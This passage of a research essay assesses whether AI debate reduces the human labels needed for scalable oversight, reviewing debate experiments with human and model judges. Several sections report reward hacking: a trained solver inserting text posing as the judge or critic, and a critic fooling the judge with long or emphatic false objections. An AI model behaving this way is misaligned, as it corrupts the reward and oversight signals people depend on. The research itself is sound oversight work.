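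## Whether debate makes each human judgement worth more

Learning theory can help estimate whether a debate's more accurate verdicts make up for the extra minutes. If people make their mistakes at random, it shows how many labels are needed at a given level of accuracy. The experiments below measured how often people judge correctly with and without a debate. None of them measured how many labels a judge model would then need, but the theory allows a rough estimate.

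### How accuracy reduces the number of labels

In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied a learner whose labels are each wrong with the same probability η, whatever the case. The number of labels that their guarantee requires is proportional to

1/(1 − 2η)².

This factor is 1 if the labels are perfect and grows without limit as η approaches a half, where the labels are no better than coin flips.

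To see where the formula comes from, suppose a judge model must choose between the correct rule and a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases. If every label is right, the correct rule agrees with all of them and the other rule with 90%. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule agrees with 70% of them and the other rule with 66%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four. If 20% are wrong, the figures are 80% and 74%, a gap of six points. A gap half as wide takes about four times as many labels to detect.

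Raising the judges' accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore makes the gap 1.5 times as wide and divides the number of labels needed by 1.5², or 2.25. In the formula, the factor falls from 6.25 to 2.78.

If the travel company needs 10,000 direct judgements at 70% accuracy, it needs about 4,400 debate verdicts at 80%. At one minute each, the direct judgements take 167 hours. The debate verdicts take 148 hours at two minutes each, but 370 hours at five minutes each. Debate saves human time only if judging a debate takes less than 2.25 times as long as making a direct judgement.

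The same gain in accuracy saves far more labels when judges start near chance. Raising accuracy from 55% to 65% cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of nine, while raising it from 85% to 95% cuts it by a factor of only 1.7. If people are already right 90% of the time, even a debate that made them perfect would cut the number by a factor of less than 1.6. On tasks that people judge well unaided, a debate would therefore have to be very quick to save any time.

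Majority votes don't reduce the number of judgements needed to offset random mistakes either. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, so the company needs about half as many verdicts, but each verdict takes three judgements. It would do better to have each person judge a different debate.

### Mistakes that more labels repeat

The formula doesn't apply if people tend to get the same cases wrong. If everyone misjudges the same 30% of claims, even a majority of 1,500 raters is right only 70% of the time, and a judge model trained on their labels learns their mistakes as if they were part of the goal.

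When people share the same mistakes, the figure of 2.25 doesn't measure how useful a debate is. A debate that corrects a third of those mistakes also raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, which no number of direct labels could do. But a debate that makes people more careful without correcting any shared mistake doesn't improve what the judge model finally learns.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, lists sources of systematic error, including people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Help from an AI system can be another source. Zhang and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong but convincing answers.

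*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, explains that a protocol has to change which questions people are asked to get around their systematic mistakes. In an invented example, people consistently trust investment funds with professional-looking brochures. A debater could direct the judge away from whether such a fund is safe and towards a question that people answer correctly, such as whether an auditor has signed the fund's accounts.

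This is a better argument for debate than the exchange rate, but it requires people to be reliable on the questions where debates end. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. It then changes the rules to let Bob declare up to that fraction of questions unreliable and rewrite the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds whichever answers Bob rewrites within that limit.

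Whether ε is small depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but if trained debaters steer half of all debates to questions in that 1%, the human answer is wrong in half the debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that, when AI systems carry out alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

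One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. A reply suggested getting more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams with more time. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little, but conceded that this chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The expert teams' answers are also human feedback, and are expensive to collect. Protecting against systematic error could therefore increase the human work that debate requires, even if each debate needs only one check.

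*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Debate might help with two of them, biased judgement and a lack of expertise. But it worsens a third, because it demands more of people's attention and reduces the number of cases they can get through. UK AISI's agenda leaves open whether giving raters more time to reflect would help or hurt, given that they would produce less data. It also cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones. A developer might then save debates for questions of medium difficulty, although a good debate could also make a very hard question easier.

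### Debates about stories the judge has not read

To test debate with human judges, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer but the judges can't. Many have used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and let only the debaters read the texts.

In the earliest of these experiments, people were no more accurate after reading one or two turns of argument. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported the results in two 2022 papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The papers did not measure how many labels debate saved, but without a gain in accuracy there is no saving to calculate.

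Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used people as debaters to stand in for more capable AI systems. Nineteen people, twelve of them students from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the website marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

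Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of the two answers, assigned at random. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debates were 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted text. If the mistakes were random, debate would need about half as many verdicts as consultancy to provide the same information, and about a third as much reading.

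The comparison favours debate, however, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, and an ordinary AI assistant may be right far more than half the time. When the AI system may choose its own answer, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known published test in which another protocol did better with human judges and a modern frontier model. Michael and colleagues also found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't found the right prompts.

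In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so nobody could reply to the judge's final reasoning. Letting those debates continue might have made the verdicts more accurate, but would also have taken more of the judges' time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The experiment took over a thousand hours of the judges' time. Like Michael and colleagues,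 Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy but not how many human labels debate saved.

According to the formula, raising judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% divides the number of labels needed by about 14. But the judges at 60% hadn't read the story and so did little better than guessing. A developer who wanted good direct judgements would give people the story.

That comparison still favours debate. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) long, and the debates were limited to 900 words. In earlier research, people who read the text correctly answered 89% of questions from the same set. Khan and colleagues expect that readers would do better on the questions used in their study, which excluded any that an annotator with unlimited time had got wrong. Even if readers were always right, debate would need only about 1.7 times as many verdicts, or about 1,600 words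 of debate for every 5,000 words of story.

This is the clearest indication in these experiments that debate could save human time compared with careful direct judging. The advantage disappears if one reader answers several questions about the same story, because after four questions the reading averages only 1,250 words per question. The advantage also depends on verified quotations, which let the judge see part of the evidence without reading the rest, and there is no such text to quote when the question is which of two vacations someone would prefer.

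### Claims that people already have views about

Judges of the science-fiction debates had no reason to prefer either answer beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people hold strong views, COVID-19. They used 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, and took the correct answers from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges.

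Each judge first decided whether a claim was true. The judge then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant arguing for a randomly chosen answer. The judge could ask questions and then decided again. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%.

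Debate helped mainly by changing fewer right answers into wrong ones. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues report that sessions took about 11 minutes on average across debate and consultancy, but they did not measure how many labels debate saved. If the mistakes were random, the improvement in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.3. Debate would then save time only if people spent more than about 4.7 minutes on each claim without it. Most people would probably decide whether a one-sentence claim is true much faster than that. Debate therefore seems to have taken more human time here than unaided judgement would have, unless it corrected mistakes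 that extra labels would only have repeated. The experiment doesn't establish how many such mistakes it corrected.

### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examines mistaken beliefs more directly. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological topics, with ten pairs of specific statements on each. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate.

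One topic was supersonic aircraft. Some people believe that nobody has ever built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The false statement in each pair fitted such a belief, so people who held it would tend to choose that statement. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the false belief.

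Of the 92 judges, 41.3% were right before the debates and 57.6% were right afterwards (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among another 80 judges, who had a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing. It is less clear that debate beat consultancy, because the two groups started at different levels. Their final scores differ by nine points, and groups of this size would show a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time. The statements came from the researchers, and no outside experts verified them.

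If 41.3% of labels are right, a judge model can't learn the correct answers from any number of them, because the opposite answers fit the labels better. Debate raised the share to 57.6%. If the remaining mistakes were random, enough labels at that accuracy would work in principle, but by the formula, a judge model would need about 43 times as many as with perfect judges, so each label is still worth very little.

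The remaining mistakes were also systematic. Among the 45 judges who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right, and the improvement within this group was not significant on its own. A judge model trained only on judgements from people who shared such a belief would learn it, even if all of them had heard a debate first.

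| Experiment | Human judges | Accuracy after debate | Comparison | Length or time | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | 84% | Consultancy: 74% | Debates 68% as long | 2.0 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 88% | Consultancy: 78%; question and answers only: 60% | Up to 900 words | 1.8; 14 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 70.1% | Consultancy: 60.0%; before debate: 63.2% | About 11 minutes per session | 4.0; 2.3 |
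| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | 57.6% | Consultancy: 48.8%; before debate: 41.3% | Up to 600 words | None, as both comparisons are below 50% |

All four experiments measured only accuracy. The break-even ratio is how many times as long as the alternative a debate could take before it used more human time overall, if mistakes were random.

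A developer could get more out of the same debates by using the judges' confidence, an idea that UK AISI's agenda also raises. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* pooled these verdicts with others from the same project and found that 61.3% were correct. Verdicts from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were correct 75.0% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total. By the formula, those 28 verdicts in every hundred are worth about 135 unselected ones. A developer could therefore discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts and learn more than by counting them all equally, unless the confident judges had heard easier debates. Selecting by confidence would probably not work with consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

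### Whether a correction carries over

Debate could save far more time if people applied what they learned to other questions. Suppose a ten-minute debate convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, and the person then judges twenty related claims correctly without help. Averaged over those twenty judgements, the debate would add only half a minute to each.

The same project tested this with another 89 people. They answered one question, read a debate about it and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it.

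The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is so close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had just heard debated. Debate may well have this effect, but the experiment does not establish it. The test of whether 58.4% was better than chance gave p = 1.0 after correction, and the 95% confidence interval, 49% to 67%, includes chance. The interval for the difference between the two debate groups runs from about −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with complete transfer or none. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so part of the rise could come from easier questions.

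### Putting a model in the judge's place

If debate mostly improves human verdicts, developers need to know whether it also improves the verdicts of models that replace people as judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and GPT-4-Turbo 76%. If the mistakes were random, about 2.1 of the model's verdicts would be worth one human verdict and cost much less. But the model's mistakes were partly systematic. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of the arguments strongly biased its verdicts, so they had the model judge each debate twice with the order swapped and limited the number of words.

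A model can also match people's accuracy without giving the same verdicts. Rahman and colleagues found that after debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, but the model and people agreed on only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with those accuracies would agree on about 58% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. When the researchers gave the model personas based on the participants, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people after debates did not improve.

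On a factual question, a developer can accept this disagreement between the judge model and human judges if the model is right more often. The disagreement matters more when the judge model is supposed to learn what people want, because the model then has to predict the human verdict. A judge model that disagreed with a customer on a third of her choices would be a poor guide to her preferences, even if it were very accurate on facts about travel.

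*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people and models respond differently to arguments. People who held false general beliefs were right 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold such beliefs, fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.2 also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

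Part of this may be an artefact. The researchers told each model to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its position if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they concede that these instructions may be hard for a model to reconcile. Without an assigned belief, the commercial models already answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. That left little room for improvement. Of the five, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

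Developers can't assume that debate will help a ready-made model judge as much as it helps people. It is also risky to assume that results from model judges apply to people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as stand-ins for human judges, and people might have responded to the same debates differently.

These models had only received instructions, though. A judge model like the one in the 2018 proposal would train on human verdicts and might learn to respond as people do. Some evidence suggests that training helps. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues judged the consultant correct about 90% of the time. His group then trained a better-calibrated judge, and stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts.

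But this kind of training itself requires human judgements. Michael said that models weren't very good at judging or debating, and that making debate work would probably take many people, a lot of feedback and the kind of investment developers already make in RLHF. He gave no figures, and models have improved since 2024, but he did not expect better verdicts alone to make debate work with little human feedback.

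## Whether a judge trained on few labels survives training against it

A judge model can agree with people most of the time and still be a poor basis for training. If the travel company's assistant finds a kind of argument that the judge model wrongly accepts, its reward rises while its advice gets worse. People then have to find these failures, label them and retrain the model, and the assistant may then find another weakness. The total number of human judgements needed includes those used in all these repairs.

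Suppose the company starts with 2,000 verdicts and each repair takes 500 more. If it uses direct judging and needs ten repairs, it collects 7,000 verdicts. If it uses debate, and the second debater exposes most tricks before they earn any reward, it might need only two repairs and 3,000 verdicts. Debate would save 4,000 verdicts even if a debate verdict were no more accurate than a direct one. But the second debater can also learn to fool the judge model, and then debate might need more repairs than direct judging.

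### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are bad but the judge model rates them above every good answer. If the company picks an answer at random, it gets one of these 1% of the time. If the assistant writes 100 answers and the company keeps the highest-rated one, it gets one of these 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection, each time making the assistant more likely to produce whatever scored well.

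More labels only delay this. If they halve the share of overrated answers to 0.5%, reaching the same 63% chance takes 200 answers instead of 100. The theorem about sample complexity doesn't rule this out, because training changes the kinds of cases the judge model evaluates.

The problem doesn't arise in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory of doubly-efficient debate, because a person answers the judge's questions in every debate. A company that wants to run a million debates with only 2,000 human verdicts has to use a judge model instead, so it loses this protection.

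In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents this. If they are right, no set of labels collected in advance is large enough to prevent it alone. They propose using debate to do so.

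### A judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) followed the 2018 proposal fairly closely. They trained GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts from the story experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. Before this training, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

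They then trained debaters against this judge, starting from the small open model Llama 3 8B. At each turn a debater wrote two speeches, the debate continued separately from each, and the judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better. Two rounds of this produced about 15,000 pairs of speeches without new human verdicts.

The researchers tested the result on 433 questions. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant, averaged over the stages of training.

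Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not taken part in the training. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also did better with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the trained judge. The debaters also quoted about twice as much of the story after training as before.

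Most of debate's advantage seems to have come from showing the judge both sides rather than from rebuttal. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read side by side the speeches of two consultants who had not seen each other's. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, gave results as accurate as two-turn debates.

This is encouraging for the idea that a judge model can learn from existing human verdicts and then supervise training without more of them. But two rounds of training with a small model put far less pressure on a judge than a million debates would. The verdicts were also about facts in stories, and they were not cheap to collect. In describing the judge's training, Arnesen and colleagues don't say how many verdicts they used, and they report results for only one trained judge, so we can't tell whether half as many verdicts would have worked equally well or left the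 judge easy to fool.

### Training with and without an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* applied much more pressure to a judge that had no special training for the task. The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME, half for training and half for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. One round of the game went like this:

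1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reasons in private, then writes a short critique. Depending on the run, his limit was 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

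The same model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob against the same judge. In a third version, a program rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

They measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

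MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.52. If Alice then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95, although she solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 71%, but its MCC falls to 0.15.

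Without Bob, Alice began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions when training was roughly 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by roughly 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell.

With Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on the test problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two, although that is only 2.1 percentage points.

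The more important result is that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without an opponent, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment, and on a task without known answers, only people could identify that moment. They would need to check about 1,300 answers at each of the two points in training to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 73% to 68%. A method that keeps accuracy near its peak could greatly reduce the number of these checks.

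Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But games between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving by 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards. Training Alice without Bob at the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay came from debate.

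The comparison also rests on three runs without Bob, four with him and one with known answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but concede that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

The experiment gives good evidence that an opponent can slow reward hacking. But the judge's instructions already described the goal fully, and debate might not protect a judge model that had learned an uncertain goal from 2,000 examples.

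### When the critic fools the judge

Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with a limit, he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Under one version of his instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and by the end of training he rarely conceded.

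The DeepMind team regards some of this as acceptable because a user only ever sees Alice's solution. Bob's job is to attack that solution as hard as possible, like a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another recent experiment that gives this view some support. On easier mathematics problems, the solver became more accurate even as the critic fooled the judge more often.

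False objections seem more dangerous when the goal is to give people what they want. A correct answer in mathematics is usually hard to attack, so Alice still does best by finding it. But a dishonest critic of travel recommendations might find it easy to make any unusual destination sound reckless. The assistant would then learn to recommend places nobody can object to, which may not be the ones its customers would enjoy.

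Choosing a word limit also requires labels. A developer can see without them that Bob is winning nearly every debate, but has to know which answers are good to find out whether a limit of 100 words leads to better answers than one of 300. The DeepMind team had known answers to check against, but the travel company would need human judgements for each limit it tried.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Alice hacked this judge very quickly when she was alone. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more, although her reply had added nothing with the ordinary judge. With both the critique and the reply, her accuracy nearly matched what it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

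This suggests that debate can partly make up for a weak judge, but a judge model trained on few labels would be weak in a different way. The judge in the experiment had the right goal and was only worse at checking whether an answer met it. A model trained on too few of a customer's choices may have the wrong goal, such as always preferring the cheapest trip. Bob would then earn his reward by pointing out that Alice's suggestion costs too much.

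The researchers also repeated the training with only 20% of the problems. Hacking began sooner, and what Alice learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematics did. The judge was the same, so this run varied the number of problems, not the number of labels. Still, it suggests that if a judge model handles a few kinds of case badly, this could affect the assistant's behaviour everywhere.

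Some simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions from Alice, much as people do in RLHF, Alice hacked it faster than when it saw one solution at a time. In early trials, using a critic that didn't learn along with Alice gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Evidence on whether the critic needs to learn is mixed. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by having a model write several versions of each speech and keeping the best. Ten versions were enough to raise accuracy by 20–40% and sometimes to cause judge hacking, but optimising the critic in this way added little.

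### When a critic improves the reward

Debate might let a developer get accurate rewards from a weaker judge by giving that judge better information. Early evidence was mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on reading questions where the judge couldn't see the text, but helped less on mathematics, programming and logic. Those experiments trained neither the judges nor the debaters.

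*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigated when debate helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer chose its own answer but had no critic.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most answers are right.

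| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
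| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic's lead over the judge in checking answers predicts where debate helped, but the gap in problem-solving does not. The first pair differs by 8.5 points in problem-solving and gained a lot from debate, while the last differs by 13.2 points and gained nothing.

In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the system for being wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

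One follow-up comes close to measuring the trade-off between debate and judge quality. When the researchers replaced the first pair's 35B judge with the 122B model, the score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score under debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3, and the small judge with a critic did at least as well as the large judge without one.

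A critic can help a smaller judge model match a larger one working without a critic, but it may not help a judge trained on a few human verdicts match a better-trained one. The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as their critics, so they were mostly relying on the critic's knowledge of programming or logic. On a question of taste, a critic that has seen no more of the customer's choices than the judge has no similar knowledge to pass on.

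The experiment used no human labels and did not train a system on the rewards. Rewards that are better at the start of training might not stay better once a proposer starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Debates as training material for a judge

A developer could also use debates to train the judge model. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li added debates to the training examples of a small model, Qwen-7B. This model then stood in for a human supervisor by labelling new examples, and a larger model, Qwen-14B, learned from those labels.

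For each question, two copies of the large model argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers trained four copies of the small model on the questions, attaching a different debate for each copy, and averaged the copies' predictions. The method needs correct labels for the small model, at most 10,000 for each task, and every version of the experiment used the same number, with or without debates.

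On science questions, the small model trained without debates was right 90.0% of the time. The large model reached 91.5% when trained on that model's labels, 92.6% with labels from the four debate-trained models, and 93.4% with correct labels. On two sets of reading questions, debate added 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

These gains are small, and much of the improvement came from combining four models. With a single debate-trained model, the large model reached 91.7% on the science questions, only 0.2 points more than without debate. When Lang and colleagues averaged four models that all saw the same debate, the result was 91.8%, so the variety of the debates seems to have helped. But testing four models without debates would show more clearly what the arguments contributed.

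The fourth task, AnthropicHH, is the only one about human preferences, so it is the most relevant to goal data. Debate raised the large model's accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2%, and training on the true labels gave 50.8%. Lang and colleagues report that debate recovered 70% of the gap between the small model and the large model trained on true labels, but that gap is only two percentage points and all the accuracies are close to chance. Neither method learned the preferences, so the result doesn't show whether debate helps a model learn what people want.

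### As the gap in ability grows

A fixed judge model falls further behind as the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful supervision depends on this gap. They had weaker and stronger models play four games, including debate, and rated general ability on the Elo scale. On this scale, which comes from chess, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

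They also studied a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. They estimate that, over a gap of 400 points, this succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time with the other three games. All four rates fall when the supervised system is stronger.

A chain like this could save labels because people would only have to train the first judge. But if the chain then had to cover another 400 points, with the same chance of success and independently of the first stage, both stages would succeed only about 27% of the time. Developers would probably want people to check each new judge before relying on it, which would require more human feedback. The model used by Engels and colleagues has no term for the amount of human feedback, so it can't be used to estimate how much a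 given number of checks would raise the odds.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to measure how a system's final performance varies with the number of human labels, with and without debate. The closest experiments use either no human labels or a fixed number of them.

| Study | Human labels | Number varied? | Trained on the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Verdicts from two earlier experiments | No | Debaters and consultants |
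| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | None in any version | No, but the number of problems varied | Alice and Bob |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | None | No | Nothing |
| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Up to 10,000 correct labels per task in every version; human preferences in one of four tasks | No | A larger model |
| Kenton and colleagues | None; AI judges | No | Nothing |

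The missing experiment would need a task that people can judge both directly and through debate. One group of judge models might learn from direct comparisons and another from debate verdicts, with a separate model in each group for 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 labels. The researchers would train a system against each judge model until the system's performance levelled off or began to fall, then ask a fresh group of careful judges to rate the results. Three runs of each combination would make 24 training runs.

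The direct comparisons should be well chosen, and the budgets should include every label people add after the system starts to hack the judge model. Otherwise a method could seem to need few labels when it only moved the labeling from the start of training to later repairs.

Suppose debate with 2,000 verdicts then performed as well as direct judging with 8,000. Debate would have saved three quarters of the judgements, but it would save human time only if each debate took less than four times as long to judge. If direct judging levelled off at a lower quality than debate however many labels it had, debate would be improving the supervision as well as reducing the number of labels needed. If the two methods differed only at 500 labels, debate would matter mainly to developers who could collect very little feedback.

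A cheaper first step would be to repeat the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues with a quarter of the human verdicts, then half, then all of them. They have published their code, and the debates already have human verdicts, so this would need computing time but no new human judges.

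## What debate adds when people can already supervise the system

A person with enough time can sometimes judge an AI system's output without help. Debate is still useful in these cases if it lets the person read less, make fewer mistakes or ask better questions. How much it helps depends on what the person would have done without it.

### Two hours or ten minutes

Suppose the travel company's assistant writes 40-page guides to trekking tours, covering distances, water, altitude and emergencies. Someone who knows the region can check a whole guide in two hours and notices a serious fault 90% of the time. In a debate, Bob names one passage he says is wrong, and the same person checks it against a map in ten minutes. Bob finds 80% of the serious faults, and the person gets 95% of the checks right.

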